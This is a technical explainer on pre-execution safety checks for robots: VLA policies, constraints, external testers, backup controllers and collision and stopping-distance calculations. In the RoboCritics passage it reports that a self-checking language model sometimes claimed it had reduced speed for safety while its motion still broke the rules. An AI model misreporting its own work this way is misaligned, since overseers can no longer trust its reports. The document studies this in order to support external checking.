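# Safety checks on robot actions before execution: collision, reachability, stability and learned criteria

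## What is checked before a robot moves

Pre-execution checking tests a robot's next movement against safety conditions before the motors receive it. A planner or learned model, called the *proposer*, generates the movement, and a separate component, the *tester*, computes whether it meets the conditions. The tester can work without access to the proposer's internals, using only the proposed movement and a description of the robot's situation.

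For a long time, few conditions were checked before a robot moved, because each robot did one job. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that about five million industrial robots are at work today and that most deployed robots still repeat a single task, such as spray-painting cars. Newer machines take instructions in ordinary language and produce movements that no engineer wrote down. Nomagic already runs a learned model of this kind in live warehouses, according to *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026). Rachman and colleagues report that roughly 2,500 humanoid robots shipped in 2024 and give a projection of 82,000 for 2026. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics and Automation News, 2026) describes a four-year warehouse programme that depends on successful trials.

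### From sensor to motor

A wheeled robot with an arm might be carrying a box down a warehouse aisle at 1.2 m/s, with a person nearby. It can brake at 1.6 m/s² and needs 0.25 seconds to react to anything new. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses the same three figures for a mobile robot on its way to a pallet.

The robot's cameras, wheel sensors and joint sensors measure different things at different rates, each with its own noise and delay. Software merges the readings into a *state estimate* of the positions and speeds of the robot, the box, the shelves and the person. The estimate may be wrong and is nearly always incomplete. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass or friction uncertain, so the robot may have a good outline of the box but no estimate of its weight.

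The proposer uses this information and its instruction to produce a proposed action, such as "continue at 1.2 m/s and hold the arm still". A controller converts the action into motor commands many times a second. The motors then produce a physical effect, in this case the robot rolling forward while the box stays in the gripper or slides. Sensors detect the effect, and the loop starts again. A correct command does not guarantee the intended effect. For example, Gao and colleagues describe a gripper that closes on command but fails to secure a cup.

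In newer robots, the proposer is often a *vision-language-action (VLA) policy*, a learned model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text on the web, and train it further on recordings of robots at work, often controlled by a human operator. Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes a popular method in which developers reassign the least-used tokens (word fragments) in the model's vocabulary to represent movements, so the model outputs motion as it would text. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists text, images and joint readings as the inputs and "robot actions as numerical values" as the output. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) explains that the larger Gemini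 Robotics 2 controls a whole humanoid while a second model plans the steps of the task.

VLA policies are slow by the standards of motor control. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, collected the speeds that developers report. OpenVLA, an open model that many researchers use for comparison, runs about six times a second on one desktop graphics card. Recent policies for arms and hands therefore usually output an *action chunk*, a short sequence of movement commands in one go. In symbols, the policy at time t returns

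A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+H−1}],

which is H actions from a single look at the scene. Chunking also reduces the build-up of small errors from step to step. NVIDIA's humanoid model GR00T N1 takes 63.9 milliseconds to compute a chunk of 16 actions and plays them out at 120 a second, so a chunk lasts about 0.13 seconds.

Some systems compute the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one, to avoid a pause between them. In a method called real-time chunking, the actions that will run before the new chunk is ready stay fixed, and the model generates the rest to follow them smoothly. A drawback for safety is that the later actions in a chunk are based on images taken before the chunk began, so they don't account for a person who has since stepped into the aisle.

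### Confidence is not evidence of safety

Many VLA policies attach probabilities to their actions. A probability reflects only how strongly training has led the model to favour that action for those images, and doesn't account for the distance to the person or the braking distance. A high likelihood under the policy therefore does not imply that a tester should authorise the action, as Or states formally. In Or's warehouse example, the planner proposes a shortcut through the aisle when the map is out of date or a pallet hides part of the floor. The instruction is harmless and the model's confidence is high, but the free space on the map may not exist.

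*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) measured how well OpenVLA's own confidence separates runs that will fail from runs that will succeed, using 100 simulated test runs across ten manipulation tasks. The score was the model's confidence in the least certain dimension of its movement, taken at two points in the run. The measure was how often a run that later failed ranked as riskier than one that later succeeded, and OpenVLA's confidence gave 0.4485, where chance is 0.5. Further training on successful and failed runs raised the figure for the same score to about 0.73, although the policy's mean success rate fell from 58% to 55%. These results cover one model on one simulated benchmark, and they concern only task failure, so a run in which the robot hits a person but still delivers the box could count as a success.

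In some models, confidence helps indicate whether a prediction is correct. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) found that Qwen's correct predictions consistently came with higher confidence, whereas for InternVL the relation changed with the type of input and the length of the history. The usefulness of confidence as evidence therefore has to be measured for each model and use. Agreement between predictions isn't sufficient evidence either, because a model can repeat the same error. Some methods decide how much of an action chunk to execute by how stable or consistent the model's predictions are, but *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) argues that neither signal establishes whether the robot can still complete the task afterwards.

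### Finishing the task and harming nothing

The standard benchmarks for VLA policies mostly record whether the robot reached its goal before time ran out. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) left the tasks of two simulated benchmarks unchanged and added a second score for safety during the run. A run counted as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, the robot shifted an object not involved in the task by more than 5 millimetres, or it tilted an object by more than 15 degrees while carrying it.

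Fifteen policies finished over 90% of the table-top tasks, but 18–28% of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one rule. The policy with the highest kitchen success rate, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, finished 81.9% of its runs and stayed within the rules in 50.1%. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because the policies learn to match demonstrated actions or end points, and that training does not penalise hitting the furniture hard on the way.

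Skill and safety are related. Across 18,000 simulated table-top and kitchen runs, 58% of failures broke a safety rule, compared with 22% of successes. These percentages depend on where the safety thresholds are set, and the simulated contact forces depend partly on the physics engine. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule, which may reflect the rule or the task more than the policies. Still, four of 26 successful runs in a small trial on a real arm were unsafe, so unsafe successes are unlikely to be only an artefact of simulation.

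Looking at safety alone is equally misleading. Few violations may mean that the robot took a careful route or, as *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) points out, that the run ended before the robot reached its goal. A tester that refuses every action would have a perfect safety record, but the robot would never move. The tester's two kinds of error therefore have separate names. A *missed violation* is an unsafe action that the tester passes, and a *false rejection* is a safe action that it refuses.

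### Mistakes that stay made

A robot's physical mistakes are often permanent, or at least expensive. Gao and colleagues note that a failed attempt can break something or leave the robot in a position where its plan no longer works. In the second case, according to *Pre-VLA* (2026), the underlying policy cannot recover from unfamiliar situations, so one wrong action leads to others until the run hits its time limit.

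There is also very little time to react when a robot applies too much force. In tests by Fan and colleagues, when a run exceeded a force limit, the longest period above the limit typically lasted one control step on the table-top benchmark and four in the kitchen, at most 200 milliseconds. There was little gradual build-up beforehand, so a monitor that waits for the force to rise will mostly detect impacts that have already happened. By contrast, objects the robot had pushed or tilted typically stayed that way for dozens of steps.

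Small error rates also add up. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day, 99% of them as intended, makes 100 mistakes daily. The Physical AI Safety Institute puts typical published success rates at only 80–90% in controlled benchmarks, with failures that could range from freezing in place to hitting a person.

Google DeepMind recommends using separate low-level controllers for collision-free motion, balance and force in addition to the model, along with safety mechanisms in the hardware. Its *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) also tells users to keep the company's robotics models out of safety-critical work, where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

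### Constraints

A tester needs conditions that a computer can evaluate. A *constraint* is a function c of the proposed action a and the state estimate s, and the action satisfies it when

c(a, s) ≤ 0.

A speed limit becomes c = v − v_max, where v is the speed that the action would produce. A minimum distance becomes c = d_min − d, where d is the smallest gap to the person during the action. The size of c is the remaining margin when c is negative, and the amount by which the action exceeds the limit when c is positive. With a force limit of 200 newtons, contacts of 201 and 500 newtons both fail, but c is 1 for the first and 300 for the second.

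Usually several constraints c_1, …, c_K apply at once, and an action passes only if all of them are at most zero. Only their signs matter, so the constraints can have different units, such as newtons and metres. The set of constraints may change as the robot moves, for example when it enters a zone with a lower speed limit. If any constraint fails, the tester blocks or changes the action, and the robot does something safer instead.

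The s in the formula is an estimate, which Or distinguishes from the true state, since nobody observes the true state in full. If s is wrong, the tester can compute c correctly and still pass a dangerous action.

The constraints in use fall roughly into four families:

- *Collision* constraints require the robot and its load to keep clear of people and objects, or to touch them only within permitted limits.
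- *Reachability* constraints require that the robot's joints and motors can perform the motion, and that a safe way out remains afterwards.
- *Stability* constraints require that the robot stays upright and in control and that its load does not tip or slip.
- *Learned safety criteria* cover dangers that nobody could write as a formula, with a model trained on data supplying the test.

### Three moments of checking

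The first check comes before deployment, when engineers, and in some cases an outside body applying standards and laws, can spend weeks or months examining the design. For the robot in the aisle, they would want evidence that it brakes at 1.6 m/s² on the actual floor with the heaviest permitted box, and that 0.25 seconds is its longest reaction time rather than its average. Google DeepMind did some work of this kind for its on-device model, tracking collision rates, motion quality and behaviour under unfamiliar conditions on specific robot bodies. Nobody knows at this stage where the person will be standing when the robot is in use.

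The second check comes just before a plan starts. The plan may be the whole route down the aisle, a path for the arm, or a single action chunk; *Pre-VLA* evaluates every chunk before the robot executes it. Because this check covers the complete sequence, it can detect that a motion which is harmless for the first metre ends with the robot stuck between a shelf and the person. The check can take a second or two for a route, but it must be faster for a chunk that has to follow smoothly from the last one.

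The third check takes place milliseconds before each command goes to the motors. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid in which a slow network handles goals, a faster one sets joint targets 200 times a second, and a third sends motor commands 1,000 times a second. A check on every joint target would have 5 milliseconds, and a check on every motor command would have one. That is too little time for a long simulation, so in practice the tester evaluates a few quick formulas on the newest state estimate. Only this check can take account of a person who stepped into the aisle after the plan began. It still depends on the work done at the design stage, because if the brakes are weaker than the figure the engineers approved, the formula will pass commands that it should have stopped.

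## The tester: its place, its verdicts and its fallback

### One pass through the tester

Suppose that the robot in the warehouse aisle is rolling at 1.2 m/s and its planner proposes to hold that speed for the next half second. The tester needs the proposed action a, the state estimate s, the set C of constraints that apply at this spot, and evidence e about how reliable the state estimate is. The evidence might include the age of the last camera frame, the health of each sensor, or a warning that the scene looks unlike the model's training data. Or writes the tester as a function G that returns a verdict ρ:

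ρ = G(a, s, C, e).

In Or's example, something blocks the robot's view, so only 0.8 m of floor is known to be free. The robot needs 0.95 m to stop, including a 0.2 m margin. The constraint c = 0.95 − 0.8 is 0.15, which is above zero, so the proposal fails. The tester sends the motors a braking command instead and records the decision. Braking immediately uses part of the margin, but the robot still stops 5 cm short of the floor it cannot see. New sensor readings then start the next cycle.

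Or's tester authorises an action only if it passes seven kinds of check: the meaning of the instruction, the reliability of the state estimate, physical feasibility, timing, the rules of the site, the availability of a fallback, and the completeness of the record. Even a harmless motion can be rejected, for example if the camera frame it was based on is two seconds old.

The verdict takes one of five values:

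| Verdict | What happens | In the aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise | The motors receive the proposed command | The floor is clear, and the robot continues at 1.2 m/s |
| Modify | The motors receive a safer version of the command | The robot continues at 0.6 m/s |
| Block | The tester discards the proposal | A standing robot stays where it is, and the planner tries again |
| Fall back | A backup controller or prepared manoeuvre takes over | A rolling robot brakes to a halt |
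| Escalate | A person decides | The robot waits while a supervisor checks the aisle |

The difference between blocking and falling back matters once the robot is moving. If the tester discards a command and does nothing else, a robot travelling at 1.2 m/s may keep rolling.

The record contains the sensor readings, the proposal, the state estimate and the evidence for it, the constraints, the verdict, and any fallback. In addition, Or wants it to include software versions, reason codes and three times: when the proposal arrived, when the verdict came, and the last moment a verdict could have changed what the robot did. After an accident, investigators could use the record to tell whether the map was out of date, a constraint was missing, or the tester was too slow.

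Recording the outcome also helps, because every component can report success even when the gripper has closed on empty air. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes robot software with a separate verifier, which examines the evidence after a task and returns success, failure or "replan". The software keeps the history in readable, append-only files.

### Why the tester stays outside the proposer

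Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that training the proposer to behave safely does not remove the need for a tester. They accept that such training can change a model's behaviour substantially, but even a well-trained model will meet situations that its training did not cover, and without a tester nothing would stop a bad command from reaching the motors. Recordings of robots at work also contain very few catastrophes, so the model has the fewest examples of the most serious failures.

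One proposal places two gates outside the model. A *decision gate* examines the plan and can reject one that is physically possible but inappropriate, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove. An *action gate* checks each command against physical limits just before execution. The gates are separate because a filter that computes distances cannot recognise the problem with the toy, while a language model that can recognise it is too slow to prevent a collision. Every command has to pass through the gates, and engineers can test or replace either one without retraining the other.

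According to Or, an external tester is also practical because developers change their models often, and the same rules apply to the old model and the new one. The logs also stay comparable across models and robots.

Separating the tester from the proposer only helps if they fail on different occasions. Suppose one proposal in 100 is dangerous. If the tester's errors are independent of the proposer's and it misses one dangerous proposal in 100, then one proposal in 10,000 is both dangerous and approved. If both components fail on the same scenes and the tester misses half of the dangerous proposals, the figure is one in 200. Kim, Chen and colleagues therefore want the tester to share no parameters or training objectives with the proposer, and as little training data as possible. They concede this is difficult when the tester is itself a large model, because models from different companies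 may have learned from the same data.

*Modular Safety Guardrails* is a position paper without experiments, so the word "necessary" in its title goes further than its evidence. Developers can also combine training for safety with testing from outside. Some experimental support comes from RoboGuard, an external tester for robots controlled by language models. According to Or, RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5% in its developers' tests. Or also says the case for a separate tester would be weaker if benchmarks showed that a model's own confidence, or a low-level filter alone, consistently prevented failures across different robots and settings.

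### Generating and testing plans

An external tester that refuses a proposal can also return the reasons and request another. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, worked out this scheme for language models that write plans and called it LLM-Modulo. The model proposes a plan, and a set of test programs called *critics* examines it. Hard critics check correctness, for example whether each action is possible at the point where the plan uses it. Soft critics judge matters such as style. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller gathers the objections and sends them to the model, which tries again. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

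The argument for the scheme divides the work in two:

- *Soundness* comes from the critics. If each hard critic accepts only plans that satisfy its constraint, every plan that leaves the loop satisfies all the constraints, however poor the model is.
- *Completeness*, meaning that the loop finds a plan whenever one exists, depends on the model. The critics can't accept a good plan that the model never proposes.

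In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues tested the loop with up to ten rounds per task. When planning trips through several cities, OpenAI's GPT-4o went from solving 3.4% of tasks to solving 40%. Ten independent attempts at the original rate would have solved at most 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10, or about 29%, so the feedback must have helped. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose only from 39% to 47%, so most of the tasks it failed at first remained unsolved after ten rounds.

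Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that language models cannot plan or check plans on their own. Their evidence came from models of 2023 and 2024, and models have improved a lot since. The soundness argument holds however good the proposer is.

Whether an accepted plan is correct depends on the critics' information about the world. Kambhampati and colleagues write that such a plan is correct "by its model", meaning the critic's model of the problem. That is nearly sufficient for scheduling a calendar, because the task description lists every appointment. For a robot, a critic can prove that a path avoids every object on the map, but the robot can still hit a pallet that someone put down a minute ago.

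A moving robot also keeps moving during retries, whereas retrying a rejected travel plan only takes computing time. At 63.9 milliseconds per action chunk, the figure given earlier for GR00T N1, ten attempts take 0.64 seconds. The robot in the aisle would travel 0.77 m in that time.

### Critics for robot programs

There is time for retries if the check comes before the robot starts. Kim, White and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCritics*, built a tester of this kind for people who program a robot arm by chatting with a language model. GPT-4o writes the program, software computes the resulting motion, and five critics examine it:

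- The space critic warns if the arm sweeps through more than half of its permitted workspace, and reports an error if it leaves the workspace.
- The collision critic measures the distance between the gripper and nearby objects, treating each as a box.
- The speed critic computes how fast each segment of the arm moves.
- The pose critic looks for "spearing", where the gripper moves fast in the direction its fingers point.
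- The pinch critic looks for narrow gaps between segments of the arm, where a hand could get caught.

Each critic returns "OK", a warning or an error, together with an explanation. The user can press a button to send the explanation to the model, which then revises the program.

Kim, White and colleagues compared these external critics with a version in which GPT-4o received the same rules in its prompt and checked its own work. On three tasks, the self-checking model stopped after 2.3 attempts on average, and its programs scored 6.3 out of 10. With external critics, the model used all five permitted attempts and its programs scored 7.7. The self-checking model sometimes wrote that it had reduced the speed for safety when the motion still broke the rules. The critics that gave the feedback also assigned the scores, so some improvement was to be expected.

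In a study with 18 participants, those who had critics wrote higher-scoring programs on the two easier tasks (6.8 against 5.6 and 6.7 against 5.4). They also scored higher on the hardest task, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The same critics did the scoring, and nobody has compared their verdicts with those of robotics experts.

The critics were better at finding problems than the model was at fixing them. Pinch points often remained after five attempts, partly because the model had only a small library of commands. One participant said that a fix left the arm stuck trying to avoid an object it could have moved above. Participants could choose which critics to switch on, so the checks in *RoboCritics* are closer to advice than to requirements that every command must meet.

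### Backup controllers, from Simplex to fighter jets

A moving robot needs a fallback ready to take over when the tester rejects an action. The standard design in control engineering is the *Simplex architecture*. As *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it, a high-performance controller does the normal work, and a verified baseline controller takes over when safety conditions are threatened. Engineers have to verify the simpler baseline and the switching logic, but not the high-performance controller, which can be complicated or learned. The switch has to happen while the baseline can still recover the robot. If it can recover from a tilt of up to 10 degrees, switching at 12 degrees is too late.

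*Shielding* applies a similar idea to agents that choose from a list of actions. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues proposed it for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Before the agent starts, software uses a simplified model of the world to work out which actions in each situation leave the agent able to keep obeying a safety rule. The shield then removes or replaces the others. For a cleaning robot that must never run out of power, the shield would remove "continue cleaning" once the battery held only enough charge for the trip back to the charger.

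Engineers call this wider family of designs *runtime assurance*. A well-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on fighter jets, where the proposer is a human pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it. In one case, it recovered the F-16 of a student who had lost consciousness in a hard turn.

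*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's count, from about 2019, is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL also says the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, which it says cause 75% of F-16 deaths. AFRL and Lockheed Martin both helped develop the system, so neither is an independent assessor. A count of saves also leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent and the times it pulled up unnecessarily, so neither of the tester's error rates can be calculated from it.

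The US Navy will begin fitting Auto GCAS to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's F-16s will soon have it too. Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) puts the Israeli contract at tens of millions of dollars.

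Auto GCAS solves a relatively easy problem, because terrain hardly changes and the same escape, a climb, works almost everywhere. The system can wait until the last instant, which helps it meet the requirement, listed by Air Combat Command, that it activate only when necessary. AFRL notes that it relies on GPS and a stored terrain map. The map doesn't show other aircraft, and the developers built a second system for those. A robot among people has no escape that works everywhere, so its tester has to find a new one as the situation changes.

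### A way out after every step

To make refusal safe, the robot executes a step only if the tester has already found a fallback from the state the step leads to. A fallback is a finite sequence of commands that brings the robot to rest in a place where it can stay, with no forbidden outcome on the way. If the tester refuses the next proposal, or doesn't finish in time, the robot carries out the fallback it already has.

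If a robot follows this rule, one can prove by induction that at every step t, no forbidden outcome has occurred and the robot has a checked fallback (b_1, b_2, …, b_k) from its current state x_t.

- *Start.* At t = 0 the robot stands still in a safe place, and its fallback is to stay there.
- *If the tester accepts the next proposal,* the robot executes it. The tester has checked that the step causes no forbidden outcome and that a fallback exists from x_{t+1}, so the claim holds at t + 1.
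- *If the tester refuses the proposal or is late,* the robot executes b_1. The remaining commands (b_2, …, b_k) are a checked fallback from x_{t+1}, because they are the rest of a sequence that the tester has already checked. If no commands remain, the robot is at rest and stays there. Again the claim holds at t + 1.

The claim therefore holds at every step. The proof uses no facts about the proposer, which could suggest random movements without affecting the result.

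The proof holds only under several conditions. The brakes must be as strong as they are in the tester's model, the fallback must still run if the tester's computer crashes, and no other software may send commands to the motors. Because the tester can't predict x_{t+1} exactly, the fallback must work from every state that the robot and the people around it could be in by then (the reachable set). The resting place must also remain safe, which is doubtful for a car stopped in a motorway lane.

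Researchers on automated driving call this approach *fail-safe motion planning*. Suppose a car approaches a bend at 20 m/s and its sensors detect 30 m of clear road ahead. It can brake at 8 m/s², so, ignoring reaction time, it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. The planner proposes holding the speed for another 0.5 seconds. The car would cover 10 m in that time, leaving 20 m of road already known to be clear, which is less than the 25 m it needs. The tester rejects the proposal, and the car brakes at once and stops with 5 m to spare.

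If the planner had proposed holding the speed for 0.2 seconds, the car would have covered 4 m and had 26 m left, so the tester would have accepted the proposal. By then the car's sensors might have detected more of the road round the bend. Short steps let a vehicle drive less cautiously under the same guarantee, but they give the tester less time to find each new fallback.

### When no action passes

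The induction argument guarantees that the robot has a fallback, but not that it makes progress. Robots get stuck for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Sometimes the constraints conflict. Suppose the robot must stay 1 m away from people, and a person walks up to it while it stands against a shelf. Every action breaks the rule, including standing still. Designers can avoid some of these conflicts by writing the constraints differently. If the required distance shrinks as the robot slows down and reaches zero when it stops, standing still satisfies the rule again. For the conflicts that remain, designers need to rank the constraints in advance, so that the tester accepts damage to the box rather than danger to the person.

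Two testers can also be too cautious together. Kim, Chen and colleagues describe a hypothetical household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze, still holding the pan. They suggest that the decision gate should instead set a limit that the action gate can enforce, such as a minimum distance of 1 m from the child rather than the usual 0.3 m. The robot could then slow down, go round the child and put the pan down further away. The decision gate would reject the plan only if the action gate found no way to keep that distance.

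The pan also shows why stopping is not always a safe fallback. A humanoid that cuts power to its motors may fall over, and Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, writes that stopping an industrial robot midway through an action can create new risks. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers define approved exit states for each task, then test the robot by withdrawing its permission to act at random moments and comparing what it does with the approved exit.

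In a *deadlock*, every component works as intended but the robots make no progress. For example, two robots meet in a narrow aisle and each waits for the other, or a planner keeps proposing the same forbidden shortcut. The tester can help by returning the reason for a refusal, as the LLM-Modulo critics do, and limiting the number of attempts before it requires a different route. It can also look further ahead. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* adds a check that ordinary collision checks don't include, on whether a vehicle could still reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget after a command.

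The last resort is to ask a person. This takes seconds or minutes, so the robot must first reach a state in which it can wait. Gao and colleagues point out that fewer interventions require less human effort, but too little help can leave the robot unsafe or its task unfinished. The person's approval is also less reliable if they aren't paying attention. One participant in the *RoboCritics* study admitted to pressing the fix buttons without really analysing the feedback.

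## Collision: distance, stopping and permitted contact

### Shapes and signed distance

To check for collisions, the tester computes the smallest gap between the robot and anything it must not hit. A detailed model of an arm's surface has thousands of small triangles, and comparing them with every nearby object takes too long. Engineers therefore cover each link (a rigid segment of the arm) with simple shapes, often spheres. According to *MR-SPITE* (2026), spheres are cheap to check because the tester only needs to compare the distances between their centres. If a robot sphere has centre p and radius r, and an obstacle sphere has centre q and radius R, the gap is

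d = ‖p − q‖ − r − R.

For example, if a sphere on the robot's forearm has a radius of 8 cm, a sphere around a person's hand has a radius of 10 cm, and their centres are 40 cm apart, the gap is 22 cm. The tester repeats this for every pair of spheres and keeps the smallest gap. When the robot picks up a box, the tester must add the box to the robot's own shape, or the tester will pass motions that drive the box into a shelf.

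The result is a *signed distance*, which *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines as positive outside a shape, zero on its surface and negative inside. A negative value therefore means the robot and the obstacle overlap.

If the spheres cover the whole link, the true gap is at least as large as the computed one. However, spheres bulge beyond the surface of a flat gripper, so the check will reject some safe motions in narrow spaces. Smaller spheres fit more closely but require more comparisons.

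### Checking the whole path

A path can be blocked even if every pose the planner checks is clear. Chen and colleagues report that most planners check only a sample of poses because denser checks take more computing time.

Suppose an arm moves a gripper 6 cm wide at 1.2 m/s, and the tester checks one pose every 0.1 seconds, so the poses are 12 cm apart. The gripper covers −3 to 3 cm at one pose and 9 to 15 cm at the next. If a rod stands between 5 and 7 cm, the tester finds a 2 cm gap at both poses and passes the motion, but the gripper hits the rod. Son, Jung and Kim (2025), in *NeuralSVCD for Efficient Swept Volume Collision Detection*, call this a tunnelling error.

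To detect this rod every time, the tester would need poses less than 6 + 2 = 8 cm apart, or about one pose every 0.067 seconds. Even that spacing would not be close enough if only the edge of the gripper clipped the rod, and the tester may not know how thin the thinnest obstacle is.

A cheaper solution uses the gaps that the tester has already measured. If the robot touches an obstacle between two poses, some point on the robot must first cross the gap d₁ to reach the obstacle, then move at least d₂ away from it by the second pose. *ART-TEB* (2025) therefore accepts a segment of a path if

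L < d₁ + d₂,

where L is an upper limit on how far any point on the robot moves. For a mobile robot that fits inside a circle of radius R, L is the distance its centre travels plus R times the angle it turns through, in radians. In the gripper example, L is 12 cm and the gaps add up to only 4 cm, so the segment doesn't pass. The tester can then check the pose halfway along, where it finds the gripper overlapping the rod. In open space, with gaps of 10 cm at both ends, the segment passes without further checks.

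The tester can also compute the *swept volume*, which is the union of V(t) over the whole motion, where V(t) is the space the robot fills at time t. The path is clear of fixed obstacles if every point on them has a positive signed distance to this volume.

Computing the exact swept volume of a jointed arm is slow. Some planners instead wrap each short segment of the motion in a simpler, larger shape, which leads to more false rejections. Others train a neural network to estimate the distance quickly, but the estimate may be wrong. Chen and colleagues' network therefore outputs both a distance μ and a standard deviation σ for its own error. If σ_p is the standard deviation of the error in the obstacle's measured position, the path passes when

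μ ≥ α √(σ² + σ_p²),

where α depends on the probability of collision that the engineers accept. If μ is 5 cm, σ is 1 cm and σ_p is 2 cm, a 1% risk (α = 2.33) requires 5.2 cm and the path fails. At a 5% risk (α = 1.64) it requires only 3.7 cm and passes. These probabilities assume normally distributed errors, which Chen and colleagues describe as a working model.

With moving obstacles, timing matters too. A test that uses only the swept volume would reject a path across an aisle even if the person there will have left by the time the robot arrives. *ColNav* (2026) checks space and time together. In simulations of 20 runs each, when the obstacles changed course, a robot that checked only sampled poses succeeded less often than one that used ColNav with the same allowance for uncertainty. For five obstacles and 35 candidate paths, the sampled check took 2 milliseconds, ColNav took 22 and a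 swept-volume check took 42. ColNav would be too slow to check 35 paths within the 5 milliseconds available for each joint target in a robot such as Figure's, but a tester that examines a single proposed action chunk has more time and less to compute.

### Room to stop

Even if the path looks clear, the robot must be able to stop before it reaches floor that its sensors can't see. Let v be its speed, τ the delay before the brakes act, a the braking rate and m a safety margin. During the delay, the robot travels vτ. It then slows to a halt in v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The stopping distance, including the margin, is

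d_stop = vτ + v²/(2a) + m.

For the warehouse robot from the earlier sections, this gives

d_stop = 1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 m.

The tester may instead compare this figure with the reliable clearance, which is the measured clearance minus its possible error. If the sensors measure 0.9 m of free floor and could be wrong by 0.1 m, the reliable clearance is 0.8 m, and the tester refuses the proposal as before.

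Solving the equation for v shows that 0.8 m would be enough at 1.04 m/s. Doubling the original speed to 2.4 m/s would raise the stopping distance to 2.60 m, because the braking term grows with the square of the speed. On a dusty floor where the robot could brake at only 1.2 m/s², it would need 1.10 m at its original speed.

If a person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the gap must also include the distance they cover before the robot stops. The robot takes 0.25 seconds to react and 1.2/1.6 = 0.75 seconds to brake, so the person covers 1.6 m in that second. The required gap is therefore 0.95 + 1.6 = 2.55 m.

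Engineers usually take the walking speed from a standard. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective devices around machines, fixes 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 3 m while the robot stopped, so a gap of 2.55 m would be too small. (The section on reachability explains how a tester can compute where a person could be.)

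### Protective separation distance

The industrial robot standards contain a more detailed version of this calculation for *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot slows or stops to keep a minimum distance from people. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, give the formula for the protective separation distance as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

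The terms, with the values for the warehouse robot, are:

- S_h is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and stops (1.60 m).
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake (0.30 m).
- S_s is how far the robot moves while braking (0.45 m).
- C is the intrusion distance, or how far a body part can reach into the protected area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
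- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

The 0.2 m margin in the example replaces the last three terms, and the total is again 2.55 m. A real installation might need a larger margin. For a light curtain, a safety sensor made of parallel light beams, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* gives C = 8(d − 14) in millimetres, where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If d is 40 mm, C alone is 208 mm, which exceeds the 0.2 m margin.

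The formula first applied to collaborative robots through ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared this document with ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for industrial robot installations. They found that the formulas for the separation distance had moved to Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard must follow it. The contents list and foreword of the standard itself, published by ISO (2025), confirm the status of Annex L and the takeover of ISO/TS 15066. The standard does not cover the driving of robots on mobile platforms or places open to the public. For the warehouse robot, it would therefore apply to the work of the arm, while the rules for driving would have to come from elsewhere. (A later section covers the legal status of these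 standards.)

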